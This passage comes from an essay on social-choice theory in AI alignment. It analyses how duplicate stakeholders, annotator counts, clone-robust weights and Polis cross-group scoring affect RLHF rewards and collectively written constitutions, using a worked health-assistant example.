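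Milnor also identified the conditions that separate maximin from a sum of utilities. Both rules satisfy a few basic conditions, including symmetry. If we add the condition that raising everything in one column by the same amount never changes the choice, only the sum remains. If we instead add column duplication, continuity, and the condition that a half-and-half compromise between two best options is also a best option, only maximin remains. The sum's extra condition means that a stakeholder body gains no influence by rating every option two points higher than another body does. Under maximin it could lose influence, because its ratings would be less likely to be the lowest.

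### Where people differ from states

The mathematics carries over because a table of numbers can describe either case. Maskin used this to prove theorems about decisions by translating states into individuals and symmetry into anonymity. The reasons for the duplication condition are harder to carry over.

Only one state of the world will occur, and the number of states we list depends on how we describe them. Dividing "rain" into "rain before noon" and "rain after noon" doesn't change how much it rains. But all the stakeholders have to live with the default a developer chooses. A second patient is a second person even if she agrees with the first, and treating her as a repeated column would mean treating her claim as a redescription of the first patient's.

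Some stakeholder units are more like states, because their number depends on how someone chose to divide things up. An association can describe itself as one body or six, and a developer can run the same simulated nurse once or a thousand times. The argument for ignoring repeats is fairly strong in those cases.

Gustafsson thinks it is a problem for every plausible rule that sums change depending on how we divide up states, and that we need a good way to decide when two states are distinct. He considers treating two states as distinct only if some possible action would have different outcomes in them, but expects this to produce an enormous number of states. A parallel test would treat two stakeholders as distinct only if they would disagree on some possible question. Almost any two people would then count as distinct, including two P members who agree about every question on the developer's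 form. Two runs of a model might also count as distinct just because randomness in how it generates text made them disagree.

Congar and Merlin suggest that duplication invariance makes sense in some voting contexts, such as when the aim is to find a compromise or protect a minority. It can also make sense when each ranking comes from an expert or a criterion, and the differences between the rankings matter more than how many experts support each one. Their version of maximin uses rankings instead of utilities and favours the option whose worst rank is best. They note that it is equivalent to fallback bargaining, which Brams and Kilgour described in 2001. Everyone starts by accepting only their first choice, then accepts their top two, and continues down their lists until some option is acceptable to all. In the health-assistant example, no option is acceptable to everyone in the first round,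 but cautions is acceptable to everyone in the second, however many P bodies there are.

A single example can make a rule look more robust than it is. Antiplurality chooses the option with the fewest last places, so it also chooses cautions for every *n*, because nobody ranks cautions last. But refusal has three last places and full answers has *n*, so full answers comes second when there are two P bodies and refusal comes second when there are four. If the developer later dropped cautions, the number of P bodies would determine which of the other two options won.

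### Rules that give no reason to vote twice

A developer could also avoid having to check identities by aiming for a false-name-proof voting rule, under which no voter ever gains by casting extra votes. A rule satisfies participation if no voter ever gains by abstaining.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti show in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* that these two conditions together imply duplication invariance, at least when the rule always picks a single winner and voters are never indifferent. Suppose a voter adds a copy of her own ballot. False-name-proofness means she can't prefer the new result to the old one. Participation means a newcomer with the same preferences can't do worse by voting, so she can't prefer the old result either. Since she is never indifferent between two different options, the result must be the same. This protection covers only extra ballots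 identical to the voter's own, but it still rules out treating the options alike, because the rule would have to pick a winner when the only two voters have opposite preferences.

Rules that use lotteries can meet both conditions, but they are hardly useful. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies every anonymous rule that meets them and treats the options alike, even when extra votes can differ from the original. Each of these rules picks an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and picks the one that every voter prefers, or flips a coin if there isn't one.

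Under such a rule, voters can influence the result only when they all agree about some pair of options. The nine organisations disagree about every pair, so refusal, cautions and full answers would each have a one-in-three chance. Adding more P bodies, or removing all but one of them, wouldn't change those odds.

The result assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose that each one costs a fraction *c* of what a voter gains when her favourite of two options wins. If both options have some support, the most responsive rule they find gives the leader a winning probability of

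½ + c × (leader's votes − other option's votes)

up to a maximum of 1. An extra vote then raises a voter's chance of winning by at most *c*, which is no more than it costs her. If *c* is 0.1, refusal would beat cautions by six votes to three with a probability of 0.8. If *c* is 0.01, any lead of 50 votes or more is decisive. As the number of voters grows, close contests become rare, and the chance that the rule picks the majority's choice approaches 100%.

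This improvement largely disappears when supporters can share the cost. Suppose *c* is 0.01 and each voter independently favours a given option with a probability between a third and two thirds. In very large electorates, the best rule that resists cost-sharing groups would go against the majority at least 49% of the time. Cost-sharing is a realistic threat. In the FCC case, internet providers paid roughly 50 cents for each comment they bought. An industry could pay for millions of comments at that price, which no individual would have done to improve her own broadband. A developer that wants the majority's view to count will therefore still have to check who is voting.

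### Why annotator numbers matter in reward learning

The rules discussed so far also describe what happens when a developer trains a model on people's comparisons. Standard RLHF assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which answer *y* has reward r(y) and beats answer *z* with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The developer looks for the rewards that best fit the annotators' choices. At the best fit, a slight change to one answer's reward can't reduce the loss. Halpern and colleagues show that each answer must then satisfy

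average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average share of annotators who prefer y to z

where both averages are over the candidate answers *z*, and an answer compared with itself counts as half a win. The right-hand side is the answer's Borda score, rescaled. The left-hand side goes up whenever r(y) does. So an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

Suppose annotators with the preferences of P, Q and R compare refusal, cautions and full answers, and see each pair equally often. With four P annotators, refusal and cautions each win 57% of their comparisons with other answers, and their fitted rewards are equal. With six P annotators, refusal wins 67% and cautions win 56%. If we set the reward for full answers to 0, the fitted reward is about 1.12 for refusal and about 0.80 for cautions.

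The copies have this effect because the loss gives each comparison equal weight. Recruiting more people like the P annotators therefore moves the rewards in the same way that adding P bodies moves a Borda count.

The next stage of training can greatly enlarge the difference. In the idealised version of RLHF that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β·r), up to a common factor, where β controls how strongly reward affects the result. With β = 10, a reward gap of 0.32 multiplies the ratio of refusals to cautions by about 24. With four P annotators there is no gap, and the ratio doesn't change. If the two answers were equally likely before training, adding the fifth and sixth P annotators would therefore be enough to make the model mostly refuse.

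If only the majority label for each pair is kept, reward learning instead follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise majority contests they win. With four P annotators against three others, refusal wins every comparison it appears in, and the data doesn't record that three of the seven people disagreed each time. The fourth P annotator changes the result by giving the group a majority, and adding a fifth has no further effect.

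The match with Borda is exact only when each answer can have any reward. In practice, a reward model calculates rewards from features of the text so that it can score answers nobody has rated. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, standard training can rank an answer below one that every annotator considers worse. Borda never does this. The number of annotators on each side still affects the loss, but a developer can't determine the trained model's ranking directly from the answers' Borda scores.

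### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, object to this averaging on behalf of minorities. If group *u* supplies a share η_u of the preference data, a single reward model fits the mixture

p = η_1·p_1 + η_2·p_2 + …

where p_u is the probability that members of group *u* prefer one answer to another. They prove a lower bound on the distance between the shared reward model and one fitted to a single group. The bound grows as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. They also tested this with film reviews, where a majority of simulated annotators wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. The model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored the request for concision.

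Their alternative sorts annotators into groups by their choices, alternating between estimating who belongs to which group and refitting each group's reward model. It then trains the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group does worst:

maximise over models π: the minimum over groups *u* of [average reward r_u under π − penalty for drifting from the original model]

The formula doesn't contain group sizes, so making the P group a thousand times larger doesn't change the target. Splitting it into two groups with the same reward model doesn't change the target either. The rule is maximin applied to groups, except that a model can give different answers on different occasions. In the health-assistant example, if we ignore the drift penalty, the best mixture refuses 10% of the time and answers with cautions 90% of the time. The P and Q groups then each have an average utility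 of 6.4, compared with 6 for P and 7 for Q if the assistant always answers with cautions.

The method needs rewards that are comparable between groups, which pairwise choices don't provide. A Bradley–Terry model predicts choices from differences in reward, so adding 1 to all of P's rewards wouldn't change its predictions about P annotators. But it would make the P group look better off, and the best mixture would then never refuse. Which group counts as worst off therefore depends partly on how the developer sets up the reward models.

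Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. As the minority's share of the data fell, the trained model served it worse, and the gap between that model and one trained with the groups' true rewards became wide. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results roughly matched the majority's.

This happens because group size doesn't affect the objective but does affect how accurately each group's preferences are estimated. MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model to that group's own comparisons. The main term in the bound on the estimation error is proportional to 1/√N, where *N* is the number of comparisons the group supplies, so a group with a quarter as much data has a bound about twice as wide. Training then optimizes heavily for a poor estimate of the minority's preferences.

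The 20% figure comes from one small experiment with two groups, and it probably isn't a general threshold. The error bound depends on how many comparisons a group supplies, not on its share of the total. The preferences of a group that supplies 2% of ten million comparisons may be easier to estimate than those of a group that supplies 30% of a thousand. Recruiting more majority annotators doesn't worsen the minority's estimate if the minority's data stays the same, but it does if the budget is fixed and they replace minority annotators. A developer can avoid this by collecting more comparisons from small groups, and the max-min objective won't give those groups extra weight for the additional data.

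Mukherjee and colleagues propose another remedy for groups that share some values. Their method learns a common set of traits from everyone's comparisons, and uses each group's data only to estimate how much that group cares about each trait. In tests on sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, it improved on MaxMin-RLHF's win rate by up to 20%. It should help least when a minority cares about something that doesn't show up in anyone else's comparisons.

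Developers can also combine a sum of utilities with some protection for the worst off. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, derive training methods that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, and show that max-min protection is a special case. Suppose the health assistant must give every organisation an average utility of at least 3. With four P bodies, total utility is highest when the assistant always answers with cautions. With five, it is highest when the assistant refuses two thirds of the time and answers with cautions otherwise, which gives each Q body exactly 3. Further copies of P have no effect, because more refusals would take the Q bodies below the minimum. If the developer raises the minimum to 6.4, only the max-min mixture meets it, and the assistant refuses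 10% of the time.

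## Can near-duplicates be given shared weight?

Most common aggregation rules give the sixth P ballot as much weight as the first. A developer who dislikes this can keep adding up utilities but make near-duplicate ballots share weight. The simplest way is to merge exact copies before counting. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) describes this step for identical answers in RLHF data, where it has no downside. For the nine organisations, answering with cautions wins after merging, but the P bodies can undo this by making their ratings differ by 0.01.

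The developer can close that loophole by grouping ballots that are close enough to each other into clusters and giving each cluster a total weight of 1, split equally among its members. Cautions then beats refusal by 23 to 14 however many P bodies there are. But six thousand P bodies would count for no more than the single R body, as under any rule that ignores duplicates.

A compromise is to give a cluster of *n* members a weight of √n. The sixth P body then adds about 0.21 to the cluster's weight, so additional members still count for something. With *n* P bodies, refusal beats cautions when

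4√n > 6√2 + 7

The left side is P's four-point preference for refusal times P's weight, and the right side is the corresponding total for Q and R. With six P bodies, cautions wins by 34.6 to 28.9. Refusal first wins at *n* = 15, by less than 0.01. There is no particular reason for the result to change at 15. Penrose's argument for square roots doesn't provide one, because it assumes that members vote independently.

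### Who draws the boundaries?

Both kinds of cluster weight depend on what counts as one cluster. If an organiser persuades the developer that the P bodies are really several groups, perhaps divided by region or by the illness they campaign about, their weight can change even though their ratings don't.

| How the six P bodies are grouped | Equal cluster weights: refusal / cautions | Square-root weights: refusal / cautions |
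|---|---|---|
| One cluster of six | 14 / 23 | 28.9 / 34.6 |
| Two clusters of three | 24 / 29 | 39.1 / 40.7 |
| Three clusters of two | 34 / 35 | 46.8 / 45.4 |
| Four clusters (2, 2, 1 and 1) | 44 / 41 | 52.7 / 48.9 |

Refusal wins once P has four clusters under equal cluster weights, or three under square-root weights. The organiser can also try to persuade the developer to merge Q and R into one cluster because neither puts refusal first. If she succeeds, the merged cluster's average ratings are 1.7 for refusal and 8 for cautions, and refusal wins with only two P clusters, by 21.7 to 20.

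With cluster weights, an association gains less by registering more branches, but it can gain a great deal by persuading whoever draws the cluster boundaries. That may still be an improvement, since the developer can refuse. But much of the decision then depends on how groups are classified rather than how they vote, and few stakeholders will see the classification.

A similar problem arises when a person is unsure which moral theory is true. Under an approach called My Favourite Theory, she should follow the theory she finds most credible. Suppose she has 95% credence in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, and 5% in utilitarianism. If she splits the 95% equally among twenty versions of prioritarianism, which differ over how much priority the worse off should get, each version has 4.75%. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory,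 although she is still 95% sure it is false. As with equal cluster weights, the result depends on how the groups are counted, although here splitting a group hurts it rather than helps it.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, defends a principle that he and Olle Torpman proposed in 2014. It treats two theories as versions of one theory only if the person is certain she will never face a choice on which they disagree. William MacAskill objected with a case like the one about prioritarianism, since its versions do sometimes disagree and so count as separate theories. Gustafsson replies that if the objection rests on an intuition that the versions belong together, then there must be a better way of individuating theories, and My Favourite Theory could use that instead. (He now rejects the theory for another reason. It can require a plan with a lower expected moral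 value than some alternative according to every theory the person finds at all credible.)

His reply is useful for stakeholders too. If a Q member insists that four P clusters are obviously one group, she presumably has a reason, such as a shared budget or a head office that approves every submission. The developer can adopt that reason as the rule for drawing clusters and apply it to everyone, including Q. The clusters would then be based on a fact about the organisations rather than the similarity of their ballots. But people may have reasons that lead to different boundaries, and Gustafsson's reply doesn't provide a way to choose among them.

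### Weights without clusters

Even an honest developer will have trouble drawing cluster boundaries because similarity comes in degrees. Suppose six bodies rate full answers at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 respectively and agree on everything else. Each ballot is close to the next, but the first and last are fairly far apart. If the developer puts any two ballots within a distance of 1 into the same cluster, all six are linked into one cluster with a weight of 1. With a limit of 0.99, they form six clusters with a total weight of 6.

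Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, avoid clusters by computing weights directly from distances. Their main application is to benchmarks for AI models, which combine scores on many tasks. If several tasks test nearly the same skill, a plain average favours models that are good at it. They want a function that takes any finite set of items, with the distances between them, and assigns weights that add up to 1. They consider these conditions:

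- Positivity: every item gets some weight.
- Symmetry: if items can trade places without changing any of the distances in the set, they get equal weight.
- Clone fairness: items that are very close together get nearly equal weight.
- Individual continuity: if every item moves slightly and none is added or removed, each weight changes only slightly.
- Class continuity: if near-copies of an item join the set, the item and its copies together have nearly the weight that the item had alone.

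Class continuity is what most people would mean by shared weight, but together with symmetry it conflicts with clone fairness. Suppose one item stands alone and three others, U, V and W, are close together some distance away, with V and W much closer to each other than to U. Class continuity treats U, V and W as near-copies of one item, so with symmetry they share about half the total weight. V and W also count as near-copies of each other, so together they get about as much as U. U therefore gets about 1/4 of the total, and V and W get about 1/8 each. This remains true as all three move closer together, so U gets about twice as much weight as V or W even when the three are nearly identical.

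If the items then shift slightly, so that U, V and W form an equilateral triangle at equal distances from the lone item, symmetry gives each of the three a weight of 1/6. This small shift cuts U's weight by a third. If the items were patients' groups, a group could double its weight relative to its neighbours by phrasing one answer slightly differently.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep clone fairness but replace class continuity with a weaker condition, locality. Under locality, adding a near-copy of an item to the set may noticeably change only the weights of items within some distance α of the original. This protects distant items but doesn't determine how the nearby ones should divide their weight.

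### Sharing space

They then construct weights that meet the remaining conditions. Draw a ball of radius *r* around each item. Every point inside at least one ball has the same amount of weight to give, and divides it equally among the items whose balls contain it. An item's weight is the total it receives, divided by the volume that all the balls cover together:

weight of x = (1 / volume covered) × ∫ over x's ball of [1 / (number of balls containing z)] dz

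An item with no neighbour within 2r keeps its whole ball, while two exact copies split one ball. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that these weights satisfy positivity, symmetry, clone fairness, individual continuity and locality with α = 2r. The proof covers Euclidean spaces (those with ordinary straight-line distance) of any dimension. Averaging the weights for different radii also works. Computing the weights exactly would probably take too long for large sets, but random sampling gives good approximations.

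The restriction to straight-line distance matters because symmetry can fail without it. Many people would measure the distance between two ballots by adding up the differences in their ratings. The balls then become diamonds in two dimensions, and their overlap depends on direction as well as distance. As a result, two items can be equally far from a third and still get different weights.

In the health-assistant example, each ballot is a point with three coordinates, one for each rating. Q and R are 7 apart, P and R are 8.6 apart, and P and Q are 12.8 apart. With a radius below 3.5, balls from different groups don't overlap, so P, Q and R each get a third of the weight, as they do with equal clusters. With a very large radius, nearly every point lies in all nine balls, so each body gets close to a ninth of the weight and refusal wins. The winner changes from cautions to refusal at a radius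 of roughly 70. No two ballots on this form can be more than 15.6 apart, so cautions win at any radius on that scale except a tiny one.

A moderate radius also deals with the P bodies that changed a rating by 0.01. If their ratings for refusal run from 10 down to 9.95 and the radius is 1, their balls together cover only about 4% more space than one ball. With a radius below 0.005, the six balls wouldn't overlap, and refusal would win.

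Locality protects distant groups when a group submits extra copies of its ballot, but it still lets that group take weight from groups with similar views. Suppose there is one distant body with half the weight, and two patients' groups with almost identical ballots and a quarter each. If one patients' group submits a second copy of its ballot, the three similar ballots get about a sixth each. The group that copied its ballot now has about a third of the weight, the other patients' group has about a sixth, and the distant body still has half. This is a problem because organisations with similar views often compete over details.

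### Tasks are not voters

Berriaud and Wattenhofer say that equal treatment of the votes in a benchmark "is not inherently required". A reading test has no interests, so making it share weight with a similar test wrongs nobody. They also point out that weighting tasks equally already assumes something about the distance between them, such as that they are all equally different or all alike. Weighting people equally needs no such assumption, because it rests on each person having her own claim.

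Shared weighting can therefore be mathematically sound but unfair to voters, at least when the ballots are claims from separate people. The objection is weaker for units with no claims of their own, such as false identities, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer mention as another application. They note that shared weights would help regulate the influence of false identities once someone has detected them. Detection is the harder task, and it requires another method.

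If the ballots are treated as evidence of what is true, distance weights would give two medical bodies less weight for agreeing on the truth. Covariance weights can avoid this by using a record of past mistakes.

### Near-duplicate answers in RLHF

Procaccia and colleagues apply a similar idea to RLHF, where it is needed because the number of wordings of one answer can change the rewards. In the idealised setting, those rewards follow the answers' Borda scores. An answer's Borda score here is the sum of its vote shares against each of the other answers.

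Suppose there are six P annotators, two Q and one R. Refusal beats cautions, and every version of the full answer, with six votes out of nine. Cautions gets only three votes against refusal but seven against every version of the full answer. Here are their Borda scores as rewordings of the full answer enter the data:

| Versions of the full answer | Refusal | Cautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
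| 2 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 3.44 |

With four versions of the full answer, cautions gets the highest reward, although no annotator has changed her mind and two thirds of them prefer refusal. The full answer never comes close to winning, but its copies help cautions by adding comparisons against a weak answer. The proof that standard training isn't robust to copies uses a similar case, in which duplicating the last of three answers changes which of the other two ranks first.

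Procaccia and colleagues change the loss function so that answers with many near-duplicates count for less. They multiply the term for each comparison by the weights of the two answers compared. An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. This division of the space is called a Voronoi diagram. Each answer's position in the space comes from its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's content.

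For example, suppose the space of answers is a square with sides of length 1, and the data contains answers at three of its corners:

| Answer's position | Weight before | Weight after adding a near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | none | 0.395 |

The answer at (1, 1) and its near-copy have a combined weight of 0.42, not much more than the original had alone, and the other two answers lose little weight. The rewards now follow a weighted win rate, in which beating an answer counts in proportion to that answer's weight. So four rewordings of the full answer would count roughly as much as one, and refusal would keep its lead.

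Procaccia and colleagues prove that the rewards are then robust to near-copies if annotators' preferences change gradually between similar answers and the data reflects the population's preferences between every pair of answers. They interpret the weighted loss as an estimate of the loss over every possible answer, with each missing answer represented by its nearest neighbour in the data.

They tested the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They compared a dataset with near-copies to one without them. Under standard training, adding the near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. Under weighted training, the average rewards for all three topics stayed about the same.

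The test shows that the problem can occur outside the proof, and that the remedy can work when each description appears in only one comparison, a case the theory doesn't cover. But the test used one prompt and simulated annotators. Procaccia and colleagues say that it gives no evidence of how common such copies are, and that ordinary answers to the prompt might not separate so neatly into topics.

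### The objection to Voronoi weights

Berriaud and Wattenhofer criticise these weights for treating close neighbours very differently. In the square, the original answer has a weight of 0.025 while its near-copy has 0.395. If the near-copy moves to (0.999, 1), the original's weight falls to 0.00025. If it moves to (1, 1), the two become exact copies and split their region evenly, with 0.1875 each, so moving the near-copy by the last thousandth multiplies the original's weight by 750. They also object that the weights depend on where the developer draws the outer edge of the space, because an answer near the edge gets all the space between itself and the edge. Procaccia and colleagues tried several boundaries in the Paris test and got similar results.

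The jump in weight does little harm when the things being weighted are answers. The original and the near-copy win and lose against the same opponents, so it hardly matters which of them has the weight, and the robustness proof still holds. It would matter a great deal for voters, because their weight determines how much say they have. A patients' group could lose nearly all of its influence because another group had submitted an almost identical ballot that differed in the wrong direction.

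### What anonymous comparisons leave out

The weighted loss protects against copies of answers but not against copies of annotators. If the developer recruits more P annotators, the answers' weights stay the same, and the rewards move towards refusal as they would under standard training.

To share weight among similar annotators, a developer would have to keep track of who made each comparison, which standard training doesn't do. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover a population's average reward from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data and only two answers. For any algorithm, the error can be arbitrarily large, even when the population has just two equally common types of annotator.

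The proof compares two populations that produce identical data. The numbers below measure how much more reward the better-liked answer gives each annotator. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.69 means an annotator picks that answer two-thirds of the time.

| Population | Half the annotators | Other half | Average gap | How often the better-liked answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 67% |
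| Divided | 13.8 | −0.69 | 6.6 | 67% |

In the divided population, half the annotators always pick the better-liked answer and the other half pick it one time in three, which also averages to 67%. If someone always picks an answer, her choices can't show how much more she likes it, so her gap could be 13.8 or 1,000. An algorithm given only the 67% has to assign both populations the same rewards.

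The data may not even show which answer has the higher average reward, a point Halpern and colleagues also make in general terms. If 70% of annotators prefer an answer by 3 and the other 30% prefer its rival by 10, the answer wins about 67% of comparisons. But its average advantage is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.9, so the rival has the higher average reward. A developer who treats ballots as claims would want to know this, but no weighting of the answers will show it.

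Recording who made each comparison helps a developer identify groups of like-minded annotators. In models that Halpern and colleagues survey, two comparisons per annotator are enough, under mild conditions, to work out what types of voter there are and how common each type is. With only one comparison per annotator, a developer can't distinguish a population of indifferent people from one that splits evenly between strong opposing preferences. The same records would show whether a group of annotators always votes together. The developer could then decide whether the group's members should share weight, though for many questions of value they shouldn't.

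### Choosing the distance

Every method that uses distances requires someone to define the distance between two items. Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave that choice to whoever applies their method. Halpern and colleagues similarly note that the weighted loss's guarantee holds only for a given embedding, distance measure and space of answers. The developer therefore still has to decide what counts as close, even though it no longer has to search for duplicates.

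The choice of which options to include on the form can change a stakeholder group's weight even when nobody's opinion has changed. Q and R are 7 apart when the form includes all three options, largely because they disagree about full answers. If the developer drops that option and their other ratings stay the same, they are 3.6 apart. A developer that puts ballots within 5 of each other into one cluster would then combine Q and R, raising P's share under equal cluster weights from a third to a half.

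The choice of questions on the form also affects which groups look alike. If nineteen of twenty questions are about tone and length, two groups with opposite views on overdoses may look like near-duplicates because they both like short answers. If the developer compares written submissions by their embeddings, two groups that use the same medical vocabulary to argue for opposite policies might appear more similar than two groups that agree, but one of which writes in legal language.

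No neutral distance measure can settle these cases, because every measure reflects a view about which disagreements matter. A developer that uses distance weights should at least fix the measure before it sees any ballots, publish it, and check whether other reasonable measures would give a different result. In the health-assistant example, cautions would win under most measures that keep P, Q and R apart. If the winner depended on the measure, the people choosing the measure would be making the decision.

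### Pretending to differ

Once similar ballots share weight, groups have a reason to look different. Suppose the developer uses the ball method with a radius of 1. The six P bodies keep their ratings of 10 for refusal and 6 for cautions, but rate full answers at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 instead of all at 1. Their balls now form a chain that covers 4.4 times as much space as one ball. Here are the scores, with Q and R at a weight of 1 each:

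| P bodies' ratings for full answers | P's total weight | Refusal | Cautions | Full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 1 | 14 | 23 | 15 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 | 4.4 | 48.4 | 43.6 | 29.5 |

Refusal wins, and the P bodies lose nothing by lying, because full answers had no chance of winning anyway. A longer form would make lying even easier, since they could disagree with each other about questions that none of them cares about.

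A larger radius makes pretending harder. With a radius of 3, the same trick gives P a weight of only about 2.2, and P needs more than 3.25. But a larger radius also makes groups that really differ share weight, and once the radius passes 3.5, the Q and R balls begin to overlap. The developer can't choose a radius that affects only the pretenders. Keeping the distance formula secret would make it harder to exploit, but stakeholders could no longer check why they had lost influence.

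Organisations can also gain influence by pretending to agree with others, if the developer computes weights from a questionnaire and uses them in later votes. Six organisations opposed to refusal could fill in the questionnaire exactly as the P bodies did. The twelve would share P's third of the weight, so the real P bodies would keep only a sixth, and the impostors could then vote for cautions. Q and R would lose no weight. Under Voronoi weights, a single well-placed impostor could do more damage than six exact copies. Berriaud and Wattenhofer cite this kind of attack as a reason for clone fairness, without which carefully placed near-copies could take all the originals' weight.

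The developer could stop these impostors by recomputing the weights from the ballots in each vote. The impostors could then keep sharing P's weight only by voting for refusal. But this would also give the P bodies a chance in every vote to pretend that they differ from one another.

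## Should agreement across groups count for more than agreement within one?

Shared weight reduces a group's influence on every question, whether or not outsiders agree with it. A developer could instead favour options supported by groups that usually disagree. In the health-assistant example, all nine organisations rate answering with cautions at 6 or more, while only the P bodies rate refusal above 3. A rule that favours support from unlike groups would therefore choose answering with cautions, and adding a seventh P body wouldn't improve refusal's chances.

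### How Polis scores a statement

Polis is open-source software for consulting large numbers of people. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's by choosing agree, disagree or pass. The software sorts participants into opinion groups according to their votes and then scores each statement. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines the score as a product:

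score(s) = p_1(s) × p_2(s) × … × p_k(s)

Here p_g(s) is the share of group *g*'s votes on statement *s* that are "agree". Suppose one opinion group has 900 members, another has 100, and everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Group of 900 | Group of 100 | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI should avoid politics" | 90% | 30% | 84% | 0.27 |
| "The AI should cite its sources" | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

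Avoiding politics has 840 supporters and citing sources has 700, but citing sources gets the higher score. Each person's vote counts equally within their own group, but a group's size doesn't affect the scores, so neither score would change if the larger group grew to 9,000 people with the same mix of opinions.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software finds the groups. It codes agree as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0, and uses a standard statistical method to place participants on a two-dimensional map, where people with similar votes are close together. It then divides the map into between two and five groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly. To avoid extreme scores when few people have voted, it estimates each group's agreement as

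(1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who voted)

A group that hasn't voted on a statement therefore counts as half in favour.

Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to discuss how to regulate Uber. After moderation, the data covered 98 comments and 1,238 participants, who fell into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it. The groups disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough, but both wanted drivers to have liability insurance. Uber's opponents rejected the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but accepted that taxi services could improve. A single yes-or-no vote on Uber would not have recorded these views.

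The score works less well when people know how it treats their votes. Suppose P, Q and R are the three opinion groups in the health-assistant example, and a body agrees with any option it rates at 6 or more. Cautions scores 7/8 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.44, and refusal scores 7/8 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 0.07. But if all six P bodies pretend to reject cautions, the score for cautions drops to 1/8 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.06 and refusal wins narrowly. Polis isn't meant for nine voters, but with large groups the same trick would push both scores close to zero, and the P group would block the compromise without getting its own way.

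### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write a constitution with members of the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that they recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. They left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because such participants had caused data problems in a pilot. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced repetition. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

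Moderators removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. Polis found two opinion groups. The statements' scores averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with no obvious cutoff. Huang and colleagues decided to include 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the threshold at 0.723.

With two groups, a statement supported by about 85% of each just reaches that threshold. A statement with unanimous support in one group needs support from 72.3% of the other. If the groups had 900 and 100 members, 28 people in the smaller one could keep out a statement that the other 972 participants supported. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Every statement above the threshold did have a large majority, but having one didn't guarantee that a statement would reach the threshold.

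Huang and colleagues also merged statements that expressed similar ideas, so that an idea wouldn't get more weight in training just because several people had submitted it independently. For example, they combined two statements about helping users honestly into a single principle. Three people did the merging separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Anthropic's own constitution, by contrast, was repetitive and used the word "harmless" six times. Merging statements doesn't discount any participant, since everyone's votes had already determined which statements passed.

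They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The constitutions shared roughly half their concepts, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did equally well on tests of maths and general knowledge. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test for stereotypes. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness, but slightly preferred the standard model for harmlessness. The 22-point Elo gap means they would choose it in about 53% of direct comparisons.

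Although a representative sample wrote the public model's constitution, the model's answers to questions from political opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every ideological group than the standard model's. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to answer more often, which probably reflects the principles about impartiality that participants agreed on.

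The experiment doesn't show whether scoring statements across groups made a difference. Testing that would require a third model, trained on the statements with the most votes overall. The voting data is public, so someone could at least check how different a constitution based on those statements would have been. It may have been very similar, because most statements weren't divisive. Huang and colleagues also didn't directly measure whether their model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for specific principles. Bachmann and colleagues add that the process has no formal guarantees, and suggest treating it as an election with several winners, in which the candidates are values.

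### What has happened since

According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), there is clear evidence that major companies have explored democratic input to alignment, but they don't seem to have "meaningfully adopted" it. OpenAI's collective alignment project did change the Model Spec, but without a cross-group vote.

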